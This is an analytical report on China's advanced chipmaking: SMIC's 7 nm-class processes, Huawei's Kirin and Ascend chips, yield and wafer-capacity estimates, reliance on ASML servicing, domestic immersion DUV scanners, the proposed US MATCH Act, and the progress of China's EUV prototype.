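Until late 2020, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and among the first to use TSMC's 5 nm process. After it lost access to TSMC, its flagship phones used Qualcomm processors that export controls limited to 4G. In 2023 it returned to its own designs with the Kirin 9000S in the Mate 60, which SMIC made on its second 7 nm-class process, N+2. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* mentions reports that N+2 is a close copy of TSMC's N7. Huawei had therefore gone back a generation in manufacturing, and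 it stayed on N+2 for its next two flagship chips, the Kirin 9010 and 9020.

The Kirin 9030 followed in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a third process, N+3, and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner compared it with a phone chip made on TSMC's N6. In the table, gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, and cell height is the height of the standard blocks designers use to build logic. The N+2 figures are calculated from the reductions Ahmad and Wagner report.

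| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Pitch of finest wires (nm) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Pitch of next wiring layer (nm) | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

So SMIC gained about 22% in density in roughly two years, though the source of the gain is less clear. According to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, TechInsights saw little improvement in the transistors' basic dimensions, including gate pitch, but Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch 9.5% smaller than on N+2. Ahmad and Wagner also found several space-saving layout techniques, such as placing electrical contacts directly on top of the working part of the gate, which TSMC doesn't do on N6.

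SMIC's 32.5 nm wire pitch attracted attention because it is smaller than the 36 nm minimum that Intel's newest process, 18A, has shipped with so far. This doesn't mean SMIC has overtaken Intel, because 18A is much denser overall. Intel has less need to pack the wires on the front of the wafer tightly because it has moved the power wiring to the back.

Density also doesn't measure performance. The Kirin 9030's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's small power-saving cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Apple's core designs explain some of this gap, but TSMC also makes Apple's chips on newer processes whose transistors need less power.

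For AI chips, the most relevant comparison is with N3P, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI puts N3P's density at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, against 113 million for SMIC's N+3, so an N+3 die has room for about half as many transistors as a Rubin die of the same size.

Huawei's flagship chip of October 2026, the Kirin 9050 Pro, did not move to a finer process. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes a computing die made on N+3 bonded to a second die made on N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Huawei gives the density as 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the previous generation, but it counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one. Huawei's figures also aren't directly comparable with Ahmad and Wagner's, because its 155 million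 for an unstacked chip is well above their 113 million. *绝境突围的麒麟芯片* (吕, 2026) quotes He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, as writing that shrinking beyond 7 nm requires EUV, which Huawei can't get. Only the most expensive of the three main Mate 90 models has the stacked chip. The other two use the Kirin 9030 and 9035, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026).

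### What yields has SMIC reached?

SMIC does not publish its yields, so the available figures come from anonymous sources, bank analysts and leakers. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a yield of nearly 40% for the Ascend 910C on N+2, according to Tsai and Li in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Huawei was aiming for 60%. The bank Mizuho estimated about 30% for the Ascend 910 series in the same year, according to the technology site Wccftech. Wccftech also reported a leaker's claim that SMIC's 5 nm-class process had a yield of 60% to 70%, which a second leaker dismissed as invented.

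These chips differ greatly in size, so the percentages can't be compared directly. For each one, the table uses the simple yield formula to work out the implied density of fatal defects, and then the yield at that density for a 400 square millimetre die, the size in the Ascend 950. It assumes that the leaker's figure is for a phone chip the size of the Kirin 9020.

| Date | Source of the figure | Chip and process | Reported yield | Implied defects per cm² | Yield of a 400 mm² die |
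|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | *Financial Times*, via Tsai and Li | Ascend 910C, 7 nm class | nearly 40% | 0.14 | 58% |
| 2025 | Mizuho, via Wccftech | Ascend 910 series, 7 nm class | about 30% | 0.18 | 48% |
| Probably 2025 | Leaker, via Wccftech | Unnamed chip, 5 nm class | 60–70% | 0.26–0.37 | 23–35% |
| 2026 | Epoch AI's assumption | Kirin 9020, 7 nm class | 70% | 0.26 | 35% |

Adjusting for die size reverses the ranking, so a 40% yield on the much larger 910C die would be a better result than 70% on a phone chip. A 5 nm-class yield of 60% to 70% would not be surprising, even if the leaker made the figure up. That leaves an estimated yield of 35% to 58% for an Ascend 950 die on a 7 nm-class process, or 62 to 102 working dies per wafer.

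Some of the remaining disagreement is probably due to people measuring yield differently. A reported yield may be for dies or for finished accelerators, which also suffer packaging losses. It may or may not include dies that Huawei sells with faulty blocks turned off. The Ascend figures are also hard to check. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained dies from TSMC.

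Huawei's Ascend line had reportedly just become profitable for the first time, with a yield of 40%. A yield that low would be ruinous for a company competing with TSMC, but it can be good enough when customers have few other places to buy.

### Who gets SMIC's advanced wafers?

Estimates of capacity disagree even more than those of yield. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave what they called a conservative estimate that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But in February 2026 the newspaper *Nikkei* put all of China's output of such wafers below 20,000 a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Output falls short of capacity when installed tools are not fully used, which may explain part of the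 difference, but hardly all of it.

As a rough calculation, suppose Huawei made all 1.5 million of its Ascend chips for 2026 with the 950's dies. At two dies per chip, 62 working dies per wafer and an 80% packaging yield, it would need about 5,000 wafers a month. If it also made 40 million phone chips a year at a 70% yield, they would take another 9,000. That would leave fewer than 6,000 wafers a month for all other Chinese designers on *Nikkei*'s figure, or about 46,000 on Patel and Kourabi's figure for 2026.

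Recent news suggests that wafers are scarce. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Cambricon, one of the larger contenders, wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but according to Tom's Hardware it can do so only if SMIC shifts capacity from other important customers. SMIC's fabs as a whole, including those for older chips, ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and the company was raising prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In November, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that the industry expected a severe shortage in 2027 that would last until mid-2028 or later (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

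Patel and Kourabi had expected memory, rather than SMIC's wafers, to limit Huawei. Both shortages can exist at once, because Huawei is SMIC's favoured customer and can run out of memory while smaller chip designers are still waiting for wafers.

Other fabs are meant to relieve the pressure. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and Kourabi cite reporting that fabs they believe Huawei owns could together outproduce SMIC by 2026. *Nikkei* gives a more modest account, describing one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for research and pilot production, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, as still aiming for chips below 10 nm.

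Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry. Hua Hong may therefore advance more quickly, because it can start from a working process, as TSMC's Arizona fab did.

Beijing reportedly wants 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, and some of *Nikkei*'s sources mention another 500,000 by 2030. The additional 500,000 would take five very large fabs. Even with every tool available, fabs approved in early 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031.

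### N+4, N+5 and the 5 nm ceiling

SMIC has published no details of its next processes. Ahmad and Wagner projected them from what they saw in the Kirin 9030 and from techniques that other manufacturers have already used.

| Process | Cell height (nm) | Gate pitch (nm) | Million transistors per mm² | Similar density to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+3 | 228 | 57 | 113.4 | TSMC N6 |
| N+4 (projected) | 198 | 54 | 137.8 | TSMC N5 |
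| N+5 (projected) | 170 | 53 | 163.6 | Intel 18A, high-performance cells |

To make N+4's cells shorter, SMIC would have to pack the wires that run between cells closer together, at a pitch of about 35 nm instead of 40. By the resolution formula, a DUV scanner can't print ridges closer than about 71 nm. Double patterning halves that pitch to just under 36 nm at best, so a 35 nm layer would need quadruple patterning. A second layer, now at 38 nm, would probably need it too unless SMIC accepted less flexible wiring. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible by itself, but expect the combination to take longer, cost more and leave less room for error than the move from N+2 to N+3.

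N+5 would need a larger change, with the power wiring and some of the transistor contacts moved to the back of the wafer. This would free space on the front, so the wires there could be spaced further apart. SMIC would have to thin the wafer and align the patterns on both sides. It would then reach a density similar to Intel's, but at a much higher cost.

Epoch AI expects SMIC's N+4 process to reach AI chips in late 2028 with Huawei's Ascend 970, eight years after Huawei was getting 5 nm chips from TSMC. It expects TSMC to begin production on its 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and its 1.4 nm-class process by 2029, so SMIC's density would still be about half of TSMC's. The term "5 nm ceiling" is slightly imprecise, since N+5 would be denser than TSMC's N5 if it came before 2030. But SMIC has already used many of the easier ways to save space, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made advanced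 scanners in time to help.

### How much further could DUV go?

Quadruple patterning can turn an 80 nm pitch into 20 nm, which is finer than the 26 nm of a single EUV exposure, so the laws of optics don't limit SMIC to 5 nm. But the technique multiplies only parallel lines. The cuts in those lines and the holes that connect one layer to the next still need separate exposures, and finer patterns need more of them.

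Patel and Kourabi think that even ASML's older NXT:1980 scanners can probably go beyond 7 nm if a manufacturer can ignore low throughput and yield or get someone to subsidise them. China has good reasons to pay, because its AI companies have limited access to foreign chips and, as Patel, Nishball and Xie argue, it has enough electricity to tolerate inefficient ones. One of the leakers in the dispute over SMIC's yields claimed that using DUV makes its 5 nm chips cost about 50% more. If that rumour is true, a government that wants domestic chips could bear the extra cost.

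The lost output may matter more than the added expense. If the Ascend 950's whole logic die shrank in line with density, its area would fall from 400 to about 329 square millimetres on N+4. With defect density unchanged at 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre, each wafer would yield about 91 working dies instead of 62. That gain would disappear if the extra patterning raised the defect density to 0.375, or to just 0.32 if each wafer also took 20% more scanner time in a fab where scanners were the limit. Until SMIC can keep N+4's defect density below that level, it would get more AI chips from the same scanners by staying on N+3.

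## Can Chinese factories run without foreign tools, parts and service?

SMIC prints its advanced chips on ASML scanners, which need regular repairs and new parts. If ASML stopped servicing them, the fabs would probably keep running at first and then lose output and yield, but nobody knows how quickly. Chinese toolmakers can already replace many foreign etching and deposition machines, but they have only begun to make immersion scanners. The first few were due in fabs for testing in 2026.

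### What keeps a scanner working

Several parts of an immersion scanner wear out. Its light comes from a laser that fires thousands of pulses a second through a gas containing argon and fluorine. The pulses erode the laser's electrodes and slowly damage its optics, so the fab has to replace whole modules from time to time. The immersion hood holds a film of very pure water between the lens and the fast-moving wafer. If the hood wears, bubbles and stray droplets cause defects. The table under the wafer wears too, and a raised spot or a trapped particle can bend the wafer enough to blur the pattern.

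The machine also drifts out of adjustment. Light passing through the lens heats it and slightly changes its shape, and the machine's position sensors shift over time. Engineers correct for this by printing test wafers and measuring the overlay, which is how far each layer lands from its intended place on the layer below. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, ASML's best immersion scanners achieve an overlay of 2.5 nm.

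Replacing a major part means recalibrating the scanner, which is much easier with ASML's software, reference equipment and engineers. ASML also sees faults on machines worldwide, whereas a fab working alone may encounter a rare fault only once and have to work out the cause from scratch.

Without ASML's support, parts that need regular replacement would probably run out first, especially laser modules and the parts that touch the water or the wafer. How soon would depend on the fab's stock of spares. Overlay could get worse before any machine stopped, which would lower yield. Multipatterned layers would suffer most because they leave the least room for error. Losing software updates would matter less at first because an installed scanner can run on its old software, but engineers would no longer get bug fixes or new ways to correct errors. This order is an inference from how the machine works.

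Chinese fabs have prepared for a cut-off. Tom's Hardware reports that they use independent engineers and grey-market parts to rebuild older ASML machines. They also have many machines to take parts from. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that more than 300 DUV machines are running in China. Chinese companies spent over $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

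Two Chinese memory makers have lost the support of American toolmakers, with different results. The US government put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in October 2018, while it was still preparing its first fab for production. American suppliers withdrew their engineers, and work at the fab stopped within months. Jinhua had also lost its technology partner, UMC of Taiwan, so the loss of service wasn't the only cause. YMTC lost American engineers in October 2022, but it already had working production lines. It kept making flash memory and later released denser chips.

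YMTC's experience suggests that a fab with trained staff and a proven process can keep running for years without American engineers. But the American limits on personnel didn't apply to ASML's non-American staff, so YMTC never had to maintain its scanners without any help from their maker. SMIC hasn't had to do that on its advanced lines either.

### Which tools can China make?

Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier and above the government's 30% target. Tom's Hardware takes these figures from China's semiconductor industry association.

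| Type of tool | Domestic share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|
| All types | 35% |
| Etching and thin-film deposition | Over 40% |
| Metrology (measurement) | 25% |
| Lithography | 18% |

The lithography figure overstates China's progress in advanced chips, because most of these machines are for older processes or for packaging. All the figures cover only one year's purchases, so a fab that bought a third of its new tools from Chinese suppliers in 2025 may still depend on foreign machines for most of its production.

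Etching and deposition are easier for Chinese toolmakers to take over gradually. A fab can try a Chinese machine on one undemanding step, compare the wafers with those from an imported machine, and move on to harder steps if the results are good. Fabs also buy these tools in large numbers, which gives the makers steady income and plenty of data on faults. Naura ranked fifth in the world among chip equipment companies by 2025 sales. Its revenue in the first three quarters of that year was 27.1 billion yuan (about $4 billion), compared with 6.05 billion yuan in all of 2020. Good etching and deposition tools also help with multipatterning.

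A scanner is harder to develop piece by piece, because its laser, lens, wafer stage, water system and software all have to work together to within a few nanometres. Many of the components come from only a few companies, and ASML has worked with some of them for decades, including the German company Zeiss, which supplies its lenses. A new scanner must also line up its patterns with layers printed by other scanners, unless the fab uses it for every critical layer. A fab needs far fewer scanners than etching and deposition machines, so a new scanner maker has fewer machines to learn from.

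China is also weak in metrology, and a fab with poorer measuring machines would probably raise its yields more slowly even if its other tools were good.

Since the end of 2025, Chinese rules have required companies adding fab capacity to buy at least half of the equipment from Chinese suppliers. This may not guarantee customers for Chinese scanners, although Tom's Hardware argues that it does. If a fab spends a quarter of its tool budget on lithography, it can import every scanner and still comply by buying two-thirds of its other equipment from Chinese suppliers.

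Industry leaders are less confident than one might expect from the sales figures. In March 2026, SMIC co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software company Empyrean called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for national consolidation. The government is now directing more of the $47.5 billion in its third national chip fund towards lithography and design software.

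### China's immersion scanners

In late July 2026, press reports said that a Chinese manufacturer had begun low-volume production of immersion DUV scanners. The manufacturer planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. ASML's market value fell by about $44 billion on the news. Some reports wrongly called the machine an EUV scanner, which would have been a much bigger advance, but Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes it as an immersion DUV machine.

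Three companies are involved:

- SMEE is the established state scanner maker. Its most advanced product on sale is the SSA600 series, a dry scanner for 90 nm-class chips. It announced a 28 nm-class immersion machine, the SSA/800, in 2023, but no fab has put one into use.
- Yuliangsheng is a Huawei-affiliated startup from 2022. SMIC was testing its immersion scanner by September 2025, and the company may have delivered three machines to fabs by the end of that year.
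- Shanghai Aishengna is a state-owned company created in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital. It took in engineers from both SMEE and Yuliangsheng, and Reuters named it as the manufacturer of the new machines.

Yuliangsheng's scanner reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in a single exposure and can reach 7 nm, or in theory 5 nm, through multipatterning. The *Financial Times* compared its design to that of ASML's NXT:1950i, which went on sale in 2008. An old design can still be useful, but the scanner would have to be accurate enough for repeated exposures and reliable enough to run day and night.

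When Tom's Hardware examined the programme shortly after the July reports, nobody had published the machine's throughput or overlay. The manufacturer hadn't shown the machine in public or confirmed the production plan. A government contract that SMEE won in December 2025 gives some indication of what the company can deliver, though it was for an older type of scanner that uses 248 nm light. The specified overlay was 15 nm, six times ASML's 2.5 nm and nearly twice the 8 nm margin for a cut between 16 nm lines. The new immersion machine should do better, but it isn't clear by how much.

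The scanner's makers still import many critical components from Japan, which could stop exporting them. Supplier delays have already held the 2026 plan to about five machines. The target of 20 machines in 2027 depends on continued Japanese supplies or on Chinese replacements that don't yet exist in sufficient numbers.

The first machines are due at SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for validation, in which engineers check whether the machines print good wafers consistently. SMIC aimed to bring the Yuliangsheng scanner into production lines from 2027, at least 16 months after tests began. If the machines delivered at the end of 2026 take as long, they will enter production in spring 2028 at the earliest. The most useful result would be a fab's own figures for the throughput and yield of finished wafers.

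### How many scanners does China need?

ASML installs about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year, so five Chinese machines amount to less than 4% of its output. But ASML supplies the whole world, and China's production of advanced logic chips is small. A better comparison is with the number of scanners that production needs:

$$\text{scanners} = \frac{\text{wafers per month} \times \text{immersion exposures per wafer}}{\text{exposures per scanner per month}}$$

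An exposure here means one pass of a whole wafer through the scanner. ASML's best immersion machines can process 330 wafers an hour, or about 238,000 exposures in a 30-day month of nonstop running. Scanners also stop for maintenance and calibration and wait for wafers, so this estimate assumes half that number, 119,000. SMIC doesn't publish how many immersion exposures each wafer needs, so the estimate assumes 40 for a 7 nm-class chip.

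Estimates of China's advanced capacity in 2026 range from *Nikkei*'s figure of below 20,000 wafers a month to the 60,000 that Patel and Kourabi expected for SMIC. For 20,000 wafers, the calculation gives

$$\frac{20{,}000 \times 40}{119{,}000} \approx 7$$

scanners, and for 60,000 it gives about 20. If the new Chinese scanners matched ASML's in speed and accuracy, two years of planned production could therefore support all of China's current advanced logic output.

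Chinese scanners probably won't match ASML's soon. A Chinese scanner that processed half as many wafers an hour as ASML's and ran for half as much of the month would do a quarter of the work. The table shows how many wafers a month five and 20 machines could support, with different numbers of exposures per wafer.

| Immersion exposures per wafer | Five machines, ASML's output | 20 machines, ASML's output | Five machines, a quarter of it | 20 machines, a quarter of it |
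|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19,800 | 79,200 | 5,000 | 19,800 |
| 40 | 14,900 | 59,400 | 3,700 | 14,900 |
| 60 | 9,900 | 39,600 | 2,500 | 9,900 |

On the slower assumption, 20 machines support about 15,000 wafers a month on a 7 nm-class process, which is still a useful amount for Huawei. Finer processes need more exposures, so they would fall towards the bottom row. The calculation assumes the overlay is good enough for every layer. If it isn't, fabs could use the Chinese scanners for coarser layers and save their ASML machines for the finest ones.

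The same arithmetic can illustrate the effect of losing service. Suppose China has 300 DUV scanners and a tenth of them fail beyond repair in the first year. It would lose 30 machines, and 20 Chinese scanners, each with a quarter of an ASML scanner's output, would replace only five of them. Overall chip production would fall, but production of advanced logic might not, because it needs only about seven to 20 good immersion scanners. Fabs could keep these running with parts from other machines, though not every DUV model has suitable parts. The first shortages might then be in older chips and memory. Domestic memory is already scarce, so Huawei could run short of it even if SMIC's scanners kept working.

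### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, now before the US Congress, would test whether Chinese chip factories can run without foreign tools, parts and service. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Republican Representative Michael Baumgartner on 2 April 2026, according to *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington.

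As introduced, the bill would stop suppliers from selling immersion DUV scanners to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and from servicing the machines these companies already have. Suppliers could apply for licences, but officials would refuse them by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The restrictions would also cover spare parts and technical support, and would apply automatically to the companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, which officials now assess case by case.

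Governments of other toolmaking countries, such as the Netherlands and Japan, would have 150 days to adopt equivalent restrictions. If they didn't, the Bureau of Industry and Security could extend US jurisdiction to foreign machines containing American technology. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, for example, the period would end on 30 May 2027.

Supporters of the bill want to act while China still depends on ASML. FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs it, argues that no part of China's AI supply chain is easier to control than DUV lithography, according to IO+. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, argues that China will use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually drives ASML out of the market. He also said the bill would help keep the growth in chip manufacturing in the United States and allied countries, according to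 MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

Chinese firms supply only a small share of China's lithography machines, which supports the argument that the machines are hard to replace. It is less certain that Washington can control them, because it must either get the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate or overrule them. Critics also warn that Chinese engineers could take apart and copy the machines they have, and that controls might speed up the development of Chinese ones.

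ASML would lose its service revenue in China, estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and as much as $9 billion in total Chinese sales is at risk. Beijing could also restrict exports of raw materials. Chinese decrees adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions, so ASML could be unable to comply with both American and Chinese law. In July, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that arbitrary disruption of supply chains "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

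The Dutch government objects to letting Washington decide what Dutch companies may export. It formally rejected the MATCH Act in November, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. Dutch critics point out that American companies keep getting exemptions. For instance, Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

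Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". Germany has its own industrial interest because Zeiss and Trumpf are two of ASML's main suppliers.

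The bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the annual US defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July their bill was in a package of amendments to the Senate version, along with two bills on AI chips, according to material published by Senator Banks's office (2026). The technology industry opposed all three bills.

Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. But on 8 December, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego's warning that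 the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to the next year if Congress couldn't amend it in time. Both accounts can be true if the leaders had agreed to include the act but not on its wording. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December, so the outcome was still open.

The disputed wording matters a great deal for the installed scanners. Faisal reports that negotiators had softened the servicing ban to a requirement that ASML get US permission to service restricted tools in China. If officials refused nearly every application, Chinese fabs would be little better off than under a ban. If they judged each case separately, ASML might be able to keep servicing machines that make older chips.

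## How long would it take China to build production EUV machines?

China probably won't have an EUV scanner fit for volume production before the early 2030s, and may not have one until the end of that decade. China already has a prototype that makes EUV light. But a fab needs a scanner that has a bright enough light source, prints accurately and runs reliably day and night. ASML took more than a decade to get from its first prototypes to a machine that could do this.

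### How an EUV scanner works

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, ASML's own history of the machine, and Fomenkov (2016), in *EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM*, a set of slides by an ASML engineer, describe most of the process:

1. A droplet generator melts tin and forces it through a nozzle, producing a stream of droplets about 30 micrometres wide.
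2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A much stronger pulse turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, and the plasma gives off light of 13.5 nm. This happens 50,000 times a second.
3. A curved mirror 65 cm across, the collector, focuses the light into the scanner. Hydrogen flowing through the chamber turns stray tin into a gas that pumps can remove.
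4. More mirrors direct the light onto the mask, which is itself a mirror with the chip's pattern on it in a material that absorbs EUV.
5. Another set of mirrors shrinks the pattern and projects it onto the wafer. The mask and the wafer ride on stages that move in step, so the light sweeps across one small area after another.
6. The light changes the resist, a light-sensitive film on the wafer. The fab then washes part of the film away, leaving the pattern.

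A good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that hits it, so after ten reflections less than 3% is left. The light source has to be very powerful to make up for this.

| Part | Main suppliers | Why it is hard to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Drive laser | TRUMPF (Germany) | Fires 20 kilowatts or more in short, precisely timed pulses; weighs over 17 tonnes |
| Droplet generator and plasma control | Cymer (US, part of ASML) | Droplet positions can vary by only about a micrometre |
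| Collector and other mirrors | Zeiss (Germany) | Need dozens of very even layers of molybdenum and silicon; take months to make |
| Vacuum and gas systems | Edwards (UK), Pfeiffer (Germany), MKS (US) | Must carry off hot gas and tin vapour while keeping the mirrors clean |
| Blank masks | Hoya and AGC (Japan) | A tiny flaw in the mirror layers can spoil every die |
| Stages | ASML and its US operations | Move quickly but must be accurate to a few nanometres, in a vacuum |
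| Resist | Mostly Japanese companies | Must record very fine lines using little light |

Several of these suppliers work for ASML under exclusive contracts. 王动 (2026) writes in *厚度决定速度* that TRUMPF and Zeiss both have such agreements, and that ASML owns about 24.9% of Zeiss's semiconductor business.

The resist also affects how fast the scanner can work. One new resist in Fomenkov's slides needed about two-thirds more light to print 13 nm lines than 16 nm lines, so the scanner has to spend longer on each exposure.

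Fomenkov gives a formula for the power of the light that enters the scanner:

$$P_{EUV} = P_{laser} \times CE \times T \times (1 - R)$$

CE is the conversion efficiency, the share of the laser's energy that the plasma turns into usable EUV light. T is the share of that light that reaches the scanner's entrance. R is the share of power that the source holds in reserve to give every exposure the same dose.

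In 2016 ASML's development source had a 20-kilowatt laser, a conversion efficiency of 5.5% and a reserve of 10%. Without other losses it would have delivered 990 watts, but it delivered 210. T was therefore about 21%, so almost four-fifths of the light never reached the scanner.

### How long ASML took

ASML started its EUV programme in 1997. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) says the company built its first working prototype in 2001, but according to Hofman, a small team only began work on the prototype that year. ASML (2006) announced in August 2006 that it had shipped its first two "alpha demo tools" to research centres in Leuven, Belgium, and Albany, New York. This makes 2006 a better date than 2001 for comparing ASML's progress with China's prototype.

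The table shows how the machines improved. The power figures for the first two machines come from WikiChip, and the figure for the strongest current light source comes from van Gerven (2026), *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*.

| Year | Machine | Source power | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Alpha demo tools | 2 W | about 5 |
| 2010 | NXE:3100, a pre-production tool | 10 W | up to 10 |
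| 2016 | NXE:3300B (first shipped in 2013) | 80 W | about 40 on its best days |
| 2016 | NXE:3350B, at ASML's factory | 125 W | 85 |
| 2018 | First machines good enough for volume production | 250 W | 125 |
| 2026 | Current machines | up to 600 W | about 220 |

ASML had expected to move much faster. Its engineers Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner (2009) presented a plan for the NXE:3100 to process 60 wafers an hour and for the NXE:3300B to reach 125 by about 2012. ASML reached 125 only with the 250-watt source, five or six years late. Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML’s road to 1000-watt EUV source power*, calls the weak light source by far the main reason for the delay.

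ASML increased the power of its EUV light source mainly by converting more of the laser's energy into EUV light. Between the NXE:3100 and the 2016 development source, it made the laser two and a half times as powerful and raised the conversion efficiency almost sevenfold, from 0.8% to 5.5%. Flattening the tin droplets before the main laser pulse was an important part of this gain in efficiency.

Besides a brighter light source, production required more reliable machines. In 2016 a collector lasted only about three months in the field, and even the best customer machines were available only a little over 80% of the time. ASML also had to stop particles from landing on the mask, and between 2010 and 2015 it reduced their number roughly tenfold each year. By mid-2016 customers had exposed more than 405,000 wafers on the NXE:3300B but still weren't using EUV for commercial products.

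Samsung and TSMC were satisfied with the machines' productivity in 2018. The first product with an EUV-made chip, Samsung's Galaxy Note10, followed in 2019. Jos Benschop, who had started ASML's EUV programme, had once predicted volume production in 2006. He told Hofman that chipmakers needed one or two process generations to learn to use the technology fully.

### What a Chinese developer can skip

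ASML and its partners had to find out whether EUV lithography could work at all. Early researchers tried wavelengths from 4 to 40 nm before settling on 13.5 nm, and ASML considered several light source designs before choosing Cymer's. A Chinese team already knows that tin works as the laser target, that two laser pulses work better than one, and roughly how powerful the light source must be for use in a fab. It can also hire people who have built EUV machines and study parts from older ones. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese machine was technically feasible and only the timeline was in question.

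Funding should also be easier for China than it was for ASML. ASML spent years persuading chipmakers to invest before Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2012 to help pay for the research. China's government already wants the machine, and SMIC can't buy a better one.

Testing is harder to speed up. If a collector has to last a year, engineers need about a year to be sure that it does. They can test several collectors at once, but if all fail in the tenth month, the engineers have to change the design and start again. Each new mirror takes months to make. SMIC would also have to develop masks, resists and process steps for the new scanner, though it could start once a prototype printed reasonably well.

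Chinese developers also face a delay that ASML didn't, because they have to develop their own suppliers or obtain restricted parts secretly, while ASML could buy each part from the best company in any friendly country. The optics are especially difficult. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even Yuliangsheng's DUV scanner uses Zeiss lenses.

### The Shenzhen prototype

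Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project had completed a prototype EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project said the machine generated EUV light but hadn't produced working chips. The government wanted the machine to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. They first tried to match the size of an ASML scanner, which is about as big as a school bus. When this failed, they made the prototype many times larger to get more power, and it now fills nearly a whole factory floor. A test machine can be that big, but a fab would struggle to find cleanroom space for several.

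The prototype's main weakness is its mirrors. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics got the machine running by finding a way to bring the EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. Other parts came from old ASML machines and second-hand markets, and some were restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV scanners while cameras film their desks.

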